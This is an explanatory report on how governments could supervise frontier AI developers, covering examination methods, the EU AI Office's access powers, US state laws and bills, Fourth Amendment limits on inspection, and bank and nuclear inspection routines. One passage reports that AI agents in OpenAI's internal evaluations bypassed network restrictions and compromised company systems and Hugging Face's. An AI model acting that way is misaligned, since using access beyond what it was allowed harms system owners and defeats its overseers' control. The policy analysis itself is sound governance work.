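# Supervisory examination of licensed AI developers: methods, access and confidentiality

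## What does it mean to supervise an AI developer?

Supervisory examination is a form of regulation in which government officials check, year after year, whether a company still deserves its licence to run a risky business. The United States regulates banks and nuclear power plants this way. Since 2025, several scholars have proposed it for frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the most capable level. No country appears to have a full regime of this kind for AI, though a few laws contain parts of it and some developers have agreed to admit outside assessors.

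A licence is the state's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The agency that grants one has to decide on the evidence available at the time. For an AI developer, that evidence might include test results for its current models, its security arrangements and its plan for halting a training run that goes wrong. This evidence soon goes out of date, because the developer trains new models, loses and hires staff, and uses its own systems inside the company, often before the public has heard of them. The conditions of a licence apply to this later conduct, so someone has to keep checking it. This checking matters more if the law licenses the company instead of approving each product. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

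### Testing, auditing, embedding and supervising

Discussions of AI oversight often conflate four activities that differ in who does the work, what gives them access and what can follow from a bad result.

A *model test* measures what one version of a model can do, such as whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon. The developer may run the test itself or invite a government institute or a private laboratory to do so. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that outsiders get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, and one release at a time. They also point out that a certificate based on a single measurement doesn't work for a system that changes between measurements.

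In an *audit*, an independent private firm checks a developer against stated criteria and issues an opinion. For example, an auditor could establish whether a developer followed its own safety framework, the document that lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The auditor would not judge whether the framework was any good unless the criteria covered that.

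An *embedded evaluator* is a private outside assessor to whom a company gives access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such an arrangement in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment. An embedded evaluator may see a great deal but has no legal powers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) states that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. It adds that bank supervision also began by agreement among the supervised banks, and that statute made it binding only later. Embedded evaluation may likewise turn out to be an early form of supervision, though nothing obliges a legislature to make it binding.

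*Supervision* is continuing oversight by an agency that can demand information and has discretion over what to ask for and how to respond. The agency is the *supervisor*, and the officials who gather and judge evidence about a company are its *examiners* (nuclear regulators call them inspectors). Part of their work is the *examination*, a planned inquiry into a company's practices that ends in written findings. Examiners can use model tests and audit reports, but their position differs from that of testers and auditors because a company cannot turn examiners away and keep its licence.

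| Activity | Who does it | What gives access | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | Developer, private laboratory or government institute | Usually the developer's consent | Results for one version of a model |
| Audit | Independent private firm | A contract, which a law may require | An opinion on whether the company met stated criteria |
| Embedded evaluation | Private assessor working inside the company | An agreement with the company | Advice, a warning or a published report |
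| Supervision | Government agency | A statute | Findings the company must answer, orders, loss of the licence |

### How supervision would work

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, is the main account of how supervision could apply to AI. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published it in 2025 as the summary of a longer legal article. Wills defines supervision as officials having both the power to gather non-public information without opening a formal investigation and discretion over when and how to act on what they learn.

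Michael Bennett explains in an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong that the two elements depend on each other. An agency that may ask for more than a standard report must use discretion in choosing what to ask for. It also needs discretion over penalties, because without it examiners could see a failure coming but do nothing about it.

Wills's scheme is based on a statute that would forbid certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power ("compute"), unless the developer submits to supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains a similar proposal and explains why the trigger should be compute when the real worry is what a model can do. Developers know in advance how much compute a training run will use, but they often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even releasing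 it, which is too late for a rule meant to apply beforehand. The paper also suggests making access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining the scheme, which would give companies a commercial reason to accept it.

Once a developer had submitted to supervision, it would send the supervisor regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. Examiners could request more information about a particular system, read internal documents, interview employees and sit in on meetings. Wills expects their first interventions to be mild, mostly spreading good safety practice from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke the licence. A company that is open with its examiners can expect lighter treatment, which gives it a reason to volunteer information. Examiners would also learn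 about capability gains the public had not heard about and how a developer uses its models internally.

The developer would still manage its own risks day to day. In a law review article on banking, Peter Conti-Brown describes supervision as risk management shared unequally by the state and the banks, in which private managers keep control of frontline risk and public officials cannot give up control of the residual risk. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a developer's safety team would test and secure its models, and examiners would judge whether that work was good enough and look more closely where they had doubts.

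### Why AI developers

The case for supervising AI developers starts with the fact that they know far more about their systems than any government agency does. Wills notes that states already rely on supervision in aviation, nuclear power, food and drug safety and environmental protection, which are all technical fields where companies have more expertise than the government and a failure can do serious harm. AI also changes so fast that detailed rules may be out of date soon after they pass, and many of the gravest risks remain speculative. Supervision would let a government build expertise and watch for warning signs before committing to rigid rules.

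Bennett is interested in a more intensive version, "dedicated continuous supervision". *Continuous* means information flows all the time, through light monitoring at short intervals and additional deeper inquiries. *Dedicated* means particular staff concentrate on one company and get to know it well. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Having examiners work in the company's offices is one way to make supervision dedicated, but Bennett regards it as optional.

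Bennett argues that three conditions make this treatment desirable. Companies have an incentive to game the rules, and predictable reporting makes this easier because they can optimise for whatever is measured. The companies are also hard for outsiders to understand, and their safety can deteriorate quickly between scheduled inspections. Two further conditions make the expense bearable: accidents must be very damaging to society, and the companies must be few. In Bennett's view, only finance and nuclear power receive this treatment in full today, and frontier AI meets all five conditions, though Bennett is unsure whether gaming is as pressing a problem in AI as it has been in finance.

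Events in 2026 lend some support to the point about speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how, between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. An outside check timed for the release of a new model could have missed all this. The episode gives no evidence on whether an examiner would have understood the traffic sooner than OpenAI's own engineers did.

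Supervision is affordable because there are so few companies. Bennett counts three to six US companies at the frontier, compared with 54 nuclear power plants. Supervising them at the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels would take roughly 45 to 120 dedicated examiners. But the number of companies may grow. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what happens if progress stops depending on ever larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of building a model and the one that uses the most compute. More companies could then compete at the frontier, by less predictable methods, and a threshold based on training compute would become much less effective. Regulators could try to create a new bottleneck, but that would concentrate the industry further and encourage companies to bend the rules in their own favour. Bennett's answer is a tiered system with lighter treatment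 for the less dangerous firms.

These conditions show that supervision could be useful and feasible for AI. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets a stricter test, under which a government should use supervision only where no other approach can reach the regulatory goal, where the goal matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. The article concludes that frontier AI passes this test, but most of the disagreement is about that conclusion.

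### Banking as the model

Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, took the argument to a wider public in a *Wall Street Journal* article of 18 May, calling bank supervision the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI companies. They argued that statutes cannot anticipate everything a bank does, that market discipline is not enough when so much depends on banks, and that banks change too quickly for one-off approval to work. They prefer this model to product-safety legislation and to an agency that approves products as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Industry fees could pay for their AI supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, while the expert staff would be protected from day-to-day political pressure. In August, Conti-Brown suggested also borrowing banking's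 stress tests, which assess whether a bank would survive a specified disaster (Knowledge at Wharton, *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?*, 2026).

Conti-Brown's own scholarship reveals a weakness in the analogy with banking. In that account, bank supervisors represent a government that has in effect guaranteed the resilience of the financial system, and they supervise banks to manage that commitment. The government gives AI developers no guarantee like deposit insurance, so the argument for supervising them has to rest on the harm they might do to other people. That makes nuclear power the closer parallel in purpose, even if banking offers more useful methods.

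### Objections and replies

Supervision gives officials considerable power, and outsiders can see little of how they use it. Wills concedes that wide discretion is in tension with the rule of law, that it can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions, and that companies may not know how to comply. Examiners may also grow too deferential to the industry, a weak form of regulatory capture. This danger is greater where a company can pay far more than the state. Bennett adds that examiners may adopt the outlook of the people they see every day, and that the confidentiality they promise in return for cooperation hides this from outsiders.

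Wills's longer article lists remedies, most of them familiar from banking. An agency can rotate examiners at least every five years, make them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, examine the same issue across several companies, and have another organisation review its work. These measures would help, but some would partly defeat the purpose of dedicated supervision, since an examiner who rotates away takes with them years of knowledge about the company.

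*Experts Everywhere*, a post on a personal blog, rejects government by experts altogether, and quotes Conti-Brown and Werbach's article to dismiss it as a plan for one more bureaucracy. It argues that examiners failed to prevent the bank failures of 2023, that the US government cannot protect AI secrets from Chinese espionage or its own leakers, and that experts should advise those who govern but not make the decisions. The first point has substance. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, notes that three of the banks that collapsed that spring were the second, third and fourth largest failures in US history. How far supervision was to blame needs separate treatment. On secrecy, Wills accepts that examiners' access would attract attackers, and Bennett suggests that examiners inspect a model's inner workings on the company's premises and never take a copy away. The post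 also cites *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ruling that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but Congress can still explicitly grant an agency discretion under that ruling, as a supervision statute would.

Critics of bureaucracy also propose alternatives, which matter more under Wills's test than the complaint itself. Bullock (2026) lists several. Dean Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, would have the government certify private regulators that compete for companies' business. Gabriel Weil would rely on strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance. Cary Coglianese would require companies to reduce risk but largely let them choose how. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the same fact as the advocates of supervision, that few firms build frontier systems, but concludes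 that the law can follow their work without a large increase in state capacity.

Wills replies to the liability proposal that lawsuits deal poorly with society-wide harm, such as the misuse of a model to develop weapons. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues from the history of finance that industry-run regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. Mixed designs are also possible. Victor Frimpong, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2026), separates what duties a law should impose from who should supervise them, and compares direct, delegated and hybrid supervision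 across five existing regimes. Together, these sources suggest that the private versions would still need a public agency behind them, but they do not meet Wills's test, which requires showing that every alternative would fail.

The last objection is that nobody knows how to measure what examiners would be judging. Bank examiners can use value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small, stated probability. Nuclear inspectors can use core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of an accident that damages the reactor core. AI has no accepted equivalent. The Council on Foreign Relations article says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) still call for a standardised, independently verified way to track the harm that AI has done.

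Bennett replies that the lack of a measure favours flexible supervision over fixed rules, because a legislature cannot set a sound numerical limit on something that nobody can yet measure. This is a persuasive argument against fixed rules, but the lack of a measure also makes the problem of discretion worse, since a company that disputes an examiner's judgement and a court that reviews it have no common standard to use.

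Examiners could fill part of the gap by asking how a developer controls its systems instead of how dangerous they are. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to name the person responsible for each consequential decision, give the date its arrangements took effect, publish figures that others can check, and show that it has used or tested its power to stop a system. Examiners could verify all of that today, though they would still have to use their judgement to decide whether a model is too dangerous to deploy.

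## What may governments inspect today, and what has been proposed?

As of December 2026, the European Union has the broadest legal power to obtain the evidence needed to check how AI developers control their systems. California receives regular reports from developers, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The US federal government relies mainly on agreements with the companies. None of these arrangements is known to give officials a right to enter a developer's offices, but a draft bill in the US Congress would station government evaluators there.

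| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who must provide what | What can follow | Officials inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | In force | Providers of general-purpose models give the European Commission documents and access to models | Fines; an order keeping a model off the market | No right of entry |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers send the state risk summaries and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
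| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large developers register, publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Up to $1 million for a first violation | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Large developers undergo a yearly independent audit | An auditor's opinion | No; private auditors |
| US pre-release framework | Voluntary; text unpublished | Companies give the government early access to models | No formal sanction | Not public |
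| White House Accord | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December 2026 | Six companies form safety teams and hire outside auditors | No formal sanction | No; private auditors |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers submit models to government testing before internal or external use | Civil penalties; blocked release | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in the Senate | Developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | No release without approval | No; private verifiers |
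| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in the House, since revised | Developers report risks and submit to private verification | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the July version | No; private verifiers |
| Amodei's outline | A company chief executive's proposal | Frontier developers accept risk assessments and outside testing | Government could block risky training | Evaluators, who need not be officials |

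### The European Union

The EU's powers cover providers of general-purpose AI models, including frontier developers that offer their models in Europe. The European Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. The Commission doesn't license developers, but it can demand evidence in two steps.

The Commission's first step is to request documents. Under Article 91 (reproduced by Springlex, 2024), it may ask for the documentation the Act requires a provider to draw up and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about models' capabilities and training. A provider that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is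 higher.

The second step is to test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may do this if the documents were not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The request must state its purpose, its deadline and the fine for refusal. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

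Article 92 mentions access to source code, but access can go further under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. It may also ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model and for every level of access the provider's employees have. It can require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. Outside experts may run the tests, and the Commission must consider whether they share owners or staff with a developer or have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and a likely infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer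 the preliminary findings.

These powers are strong over a model but weaker over the company that makes it. Neither article lets officials enter the provider's premises or question its staff. The EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission both powers over large online platforms, so their absence here does not reflect a general European reluctance to inspect technology companies. The AI Office also needs one of the two grounds before it can test a model, whereas a bank examiner can begin an examination without a particular reason.

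### State laws in the United States

The American states mostly ask developers to report on themselves. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same core elements in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts and in international rules.

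California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries give the state some view of internal deployment, but the developer designs the assessment and writes the summary, and the law gives the office no power to test the model or visit the company. The Attorney General enforces the law and can use ordinary investigative powers when there is a suspected violation.

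*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. So far the law provides much more for disclosure than for verification. The report says California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

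New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reported that registration had already opened. The office responsible is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which has experienced examiners because it also supervises banks and insurers. The Act lets them read developers' reports but does not give them the right to visit developers.

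Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. OpenAI has proposed a similar audit for federal law. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this proposed audit would not test whether the developer's public report is complete or whether its redactions are justified.

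### Agreements with the White House

Federal access to AI models depends on the developers' consent. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. The administration finalised the framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what agencies may ask for or whether agency staff visit the companies.

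The government has also shown that it can compel developers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A Lawfare analysis of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. LawAI, a legal research organisation, leaves open whether the order was wise but criticises the government for improvising with powers not designed for AI and for giving the company no due process. After that episode, a developer would have reason to doubt that cooperation is optional, and there are no published rules on what cooperation requires.

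The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September 2026, concerns how companies organise their safety work. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may choose their auditors before they know the standards.

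The accord has no basis in statute. Two weeks before the accord, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and a coalition of other organisations warned Senate leaders that earlier voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

### Bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would impose legal duties on AI developers instead of relying on their consent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most in who would inspect the companies.

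The *SAFE AI Act* comes closest to supervisory examination. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. The bill would include civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Targeted News Service reports that the bill's three sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released the draft text on 2 December.

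The draft Act has two limitations as a template for supervision. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. Testing models is also only part of what examiners do. How close the Act comes to supervision will depend on the duties the final text gives examiners.

Senator Adam Schiff's *MONITOR Act* would require advanced models to be licensed before release, with private verification organisations doing the testing. Because each licence would cover a single model, the government would need other powers to monitor the developer between releases. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and argued that the law should require every company to have them.

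Under the July version of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act*, an Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee the private organisations that check the largest AI developers, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, says this version cut the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, from 15 days in a June draft called the Great American AI Act. The July version would also have created a public register of large developers and required a yearly report to Congress on whether the audit industry remains independent of the companies it audits. Trahan has since revised the bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

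Private verifiers would reduce the need for government experts. But Khan, discussing OpenAI's plan for private assessors, argues that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided the government body is itself independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre had begun reporting informally to a White House office. A regulator in the same department could face the same pressure unless a statute protected its staff.

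### What the developers propose

Developers now ask for regulation, but they differ on whether a bad evaluation result should stop a model. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require a government evaluation before release. Khan explains that the evaluator could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore impose almost no constraint. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail their tests.

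In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is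 today. With such a high threshold, the government also could not block a model over most of the weaknesses examiners find, because these would fall well short of an imminent catastrophe.

Amodei's later outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. That power would let the government act before a dangerous model exists, whereas the October draft dealt with release and use. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

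David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture here means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. The concern is reasonable. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint as a tollbooth that a start-up would meet just as it reached the frontier, and says the effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. A threshold of $500 million in revenue, like those in California and New York, would spare most start-ups. The October draft is arguably better evidence than Amodei's outline of a company seeking convenient rules, but the remedy for rules that are too weak would be a stricter law drafted independently of the companies.

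### The constitutional limit on inspections

Any US law that sent officials into a developer's offices would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects business premises as well as homes. If the owner refuses entry, an inspector normally needs a warrant. The Supreme Court applied this rule to workplace-safety inspectors in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), but it held that an agency can get a warrant without suspecting a violation if it shows that it chose the site under a neutral plan.

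There is an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on vehicle dismantlers, and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for others like it:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
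- The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It tells owners to expect inspections and what these may cover, and it limits the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

New York's law met the third condition because it allowed inspections only during business hours, only of vehicle dismantlers, and only of their records, vehicles and parts.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception. The city required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the rule by five votes to four, noting that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels needed licences and had to meet sanitary standards, but the Court reasoned that they did not qualify because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk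 to the public welfare". Outside the exception, the Court held, an owner must have the chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand for records before facing a penalty for refusing.

Under these cases, a supervisor could obtain much of what it would need from an AI developer with little legal difficulty. It could demand test results, logs or access to a model by administrative subpoena, which the company could challenge in court before paying any penalty. Examiners would also need no warrant if the company freely admitted them. Unannounced visits raise more difficulty, as do resident examiners with a right to open files that the company would prefer to keep closed. Using private verifiers might not avoid the problem, because in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways gave their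 staff under federal regulations.

A licensing statute would therefore have to establish that frontier AI is closely regulated. After *Patel*, a licence alone would probably not be enough. The statute would need to set out the dangers to the public and impose substantial duties on testing, security and reporting. The industry could still qualify despite being new. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case, the Court refused to treat how long an industry had been regulated as decisive, because new industries such as nuclear power could then never be inspected without a warrant, however dangerous they were.

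*Burger*'s second condition, necessity, may be the hardest to meet. Junkyard owners could move stolen parts quickly, so surprise mattered. In *Patel*, the city argued that hotels could similarly falsify their registers, and the Court replied that police could obtain a warrant without telling the hotel, or guard the register until a hearing. An AI developer could likewise argue that an order to preserve its logs would be enough, and any legal duty to retain records would strengthen its case. Congress would have a better argument if it relied on what records may not capture, such as how staff respond when a model misbehaves during training.

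The third condition conflicts with one of the main attractions of supervision, the examiner's freedom to decide what to examine. The mining law in *Dewey* suggests a compromise. It set a minimum number of inspections each year, and if an operator refused entry, the government had to go to court instead of forcing its way in. An AI statute could likewise list the premises, systems and records open to examiners, set the hours of access, and let examiners choose among the listed items according to risk. For resident examiners, it could provide a permanent office and standing access to the listed systems, but require a subpoena or warrant for anything else. *Burger* limits discretion over the search itself, so the supervisor could still decide how to respond to what it found.

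## How do resident examiners and periodic inspections work?

US bank and nuclear regulators station some officials permanently at the companies they supervise and send others for shorter visits. The resident officials monitor the company's daily operations, while the visitors examine one subject in depth. A supervisor of AI developers could use both arrangements, but it would have to decide how much of the work requires officials based permanently at the company.

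### One bank examination from start to finish

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, must examine each one in full every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is sound and has less than $3 billion in assets. At a large bank, the full examination consists of many smaller ones spread over the year, each covering a single product (such as credit cards), function or risk.

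Under the OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), a manual for examiners, the examiner-in-charge of each bank draws up a yearly plan that lists the objectives, the examinations that serve them, and the workdays and expertise each examination needs. A senior official approves the plan and the examiners discuss it with the bank, so the bank should know about a credit card examination in advance. The examiners review the plan every quarter and could move that examination earlier if, for instance, card fraud were rising.

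Before an examination begins, the team sends a request letter listing the documents it wants, such as lending policies, loss figures and internal audit reports. The bank has to comply because, as the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* explains, the law gives examiners "prompt and unrestricted access" to its staff and records. The first delivery of documents is rarely enough. Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC until February 2025, describes in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) how examiners and banks go back and forth over what the bank has provided and what it means.

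Examiners can do much of the reading off site. They use it to choose what to test and to judge how far they can rely on the bank's internal auditors. They must read some of the auditors' working papers in every cycle, but an examiner-in-charge who knows the audit department well may have the team read fewer.

On-site work begins with an entrance meeting, where the examiner-in-charge explains the scope and each examiner's role. The team then interviews staff and tests the bank's controls, with more testing where the risk is higher. For credit cards, for example, it might sample accounts to check whether credit limits followed the bank's policy and whether anyone investigated the fraud alerts. Examiners discuss preliminary findings with managers as they go, which lets the bank correct misunderstandings early.

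Before the exit meeting, the examiner-in-charge discusses the significant findings with superiors at the OCC, so that the bank hears the agency's view and not just one person's. At the meeting, the examiners present their conclusions and ask management to commit to correcting any weaknesses. The OCC then sends the written findings in a supervisory letter. The bank's board also receives a report on the bank's overall condition at least once per cycle.

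The bank responds with an action plan that addresses the root causes, sets deadlines and names the people responsible. Examiners later verify from documents that the bank did what it promised, and test whether the correction works and is likely to last. If the bank had promised to retrain its fraud staff, training records would show that the training took place, but examiners would still need to see the staff handling new alerts properly.

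Hsu writes that one examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, and that its rigid structure makes it hard to treat small issues lightly. He proposes automated monitoring for checklist items, continuous monitoring based on a bank's own risk reports and audits, and full examinations only for the larger risks.

### From a question to an enforcement order

Examiners raise many points only in conversation. A joint rule from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, covers the rest and took effect on 2 November 2026. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains the new standards. In the table, "imprudent" stands for the rule's phrase "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation".

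| Step | When examiners use it | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Question or request | At any time | Answer and give access |
| Supervisory observation | A weakness too minor for a formal finding | Nothing; management decides |
| Other violation | A breach of law that leads to neither an MRA nor enforcement | Correct the breach if told to |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or a breach of banking law | Correct the weakness and show that the correction works |
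| Enforcement action | Among other grounds, an imprudent practice that is likely to cause material financial harm | Comply with an order or agreement, and in some cases pay a penalty |

An MRA and an enforcement action can concern the same practice. They differ mainly in how probable the harm must be, so examiners can issue an MRA before they could justify an order. Both are also available once a practice has caused material harm. The thresholds are lower for banks whose size, complexity or activities make them riskier.

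A bank that fails to correct an MRA does not automatically face an order. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), that failure is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. To issue an order, the agency would have to show that the underlying conduct met the stricter test, or find another ground such as a breach of law.

The rule narrows what examiners can insist on, because the two agencies want them to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, processes and documentation. The OCC had already begun to review its outstanding MRAs in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable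 standards through guidance.

An AI supervisor could use the same steps but would need different tests. A dangerous model could do great damage to other people without weakening its developer's finances, so the law would have to define harm to the public. AI also has few generally accepted standards of prudent operation. Weak processes may be the only warning examiners get. If examiners found that nobody was reading the alerts from the system monitoring a developer's AI agents, they should be able to require a correction without first estimating the chance of a disaster.

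### A nuclear resident inspector's routine

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the plant's operator to give them office space and immediate access equal to a regular employee's, subject to the usual security and radiation rules. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is on the way.

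Resident inspectors spend part of a normal day checking the state of the plant. They visit the control room, read its logs, ask the shift about anything unusual and review problems staff have recently reported. They also attend some of the plant's planning meetings. On walks through the plant, they look for things the paperwork may not show, such as a leaking valve, a blocked fire door or a safety pump lined up incorrectly. The operator continues to run the plant, and the inspectors take their concerns to its managers.

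They combine this routine with *baseline inspections*, the minimum programme for every plant, however well it performs. The residents carry out many of these themselves, for example by watching a test of a back-up generator or checking the operator's reasons for judging that a damaged component was still safe to use. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect subjects such as radiation protection, security and emergency planning. They add to the residents' knowledge of the plant because they have seen the same problems handled at many other plants.

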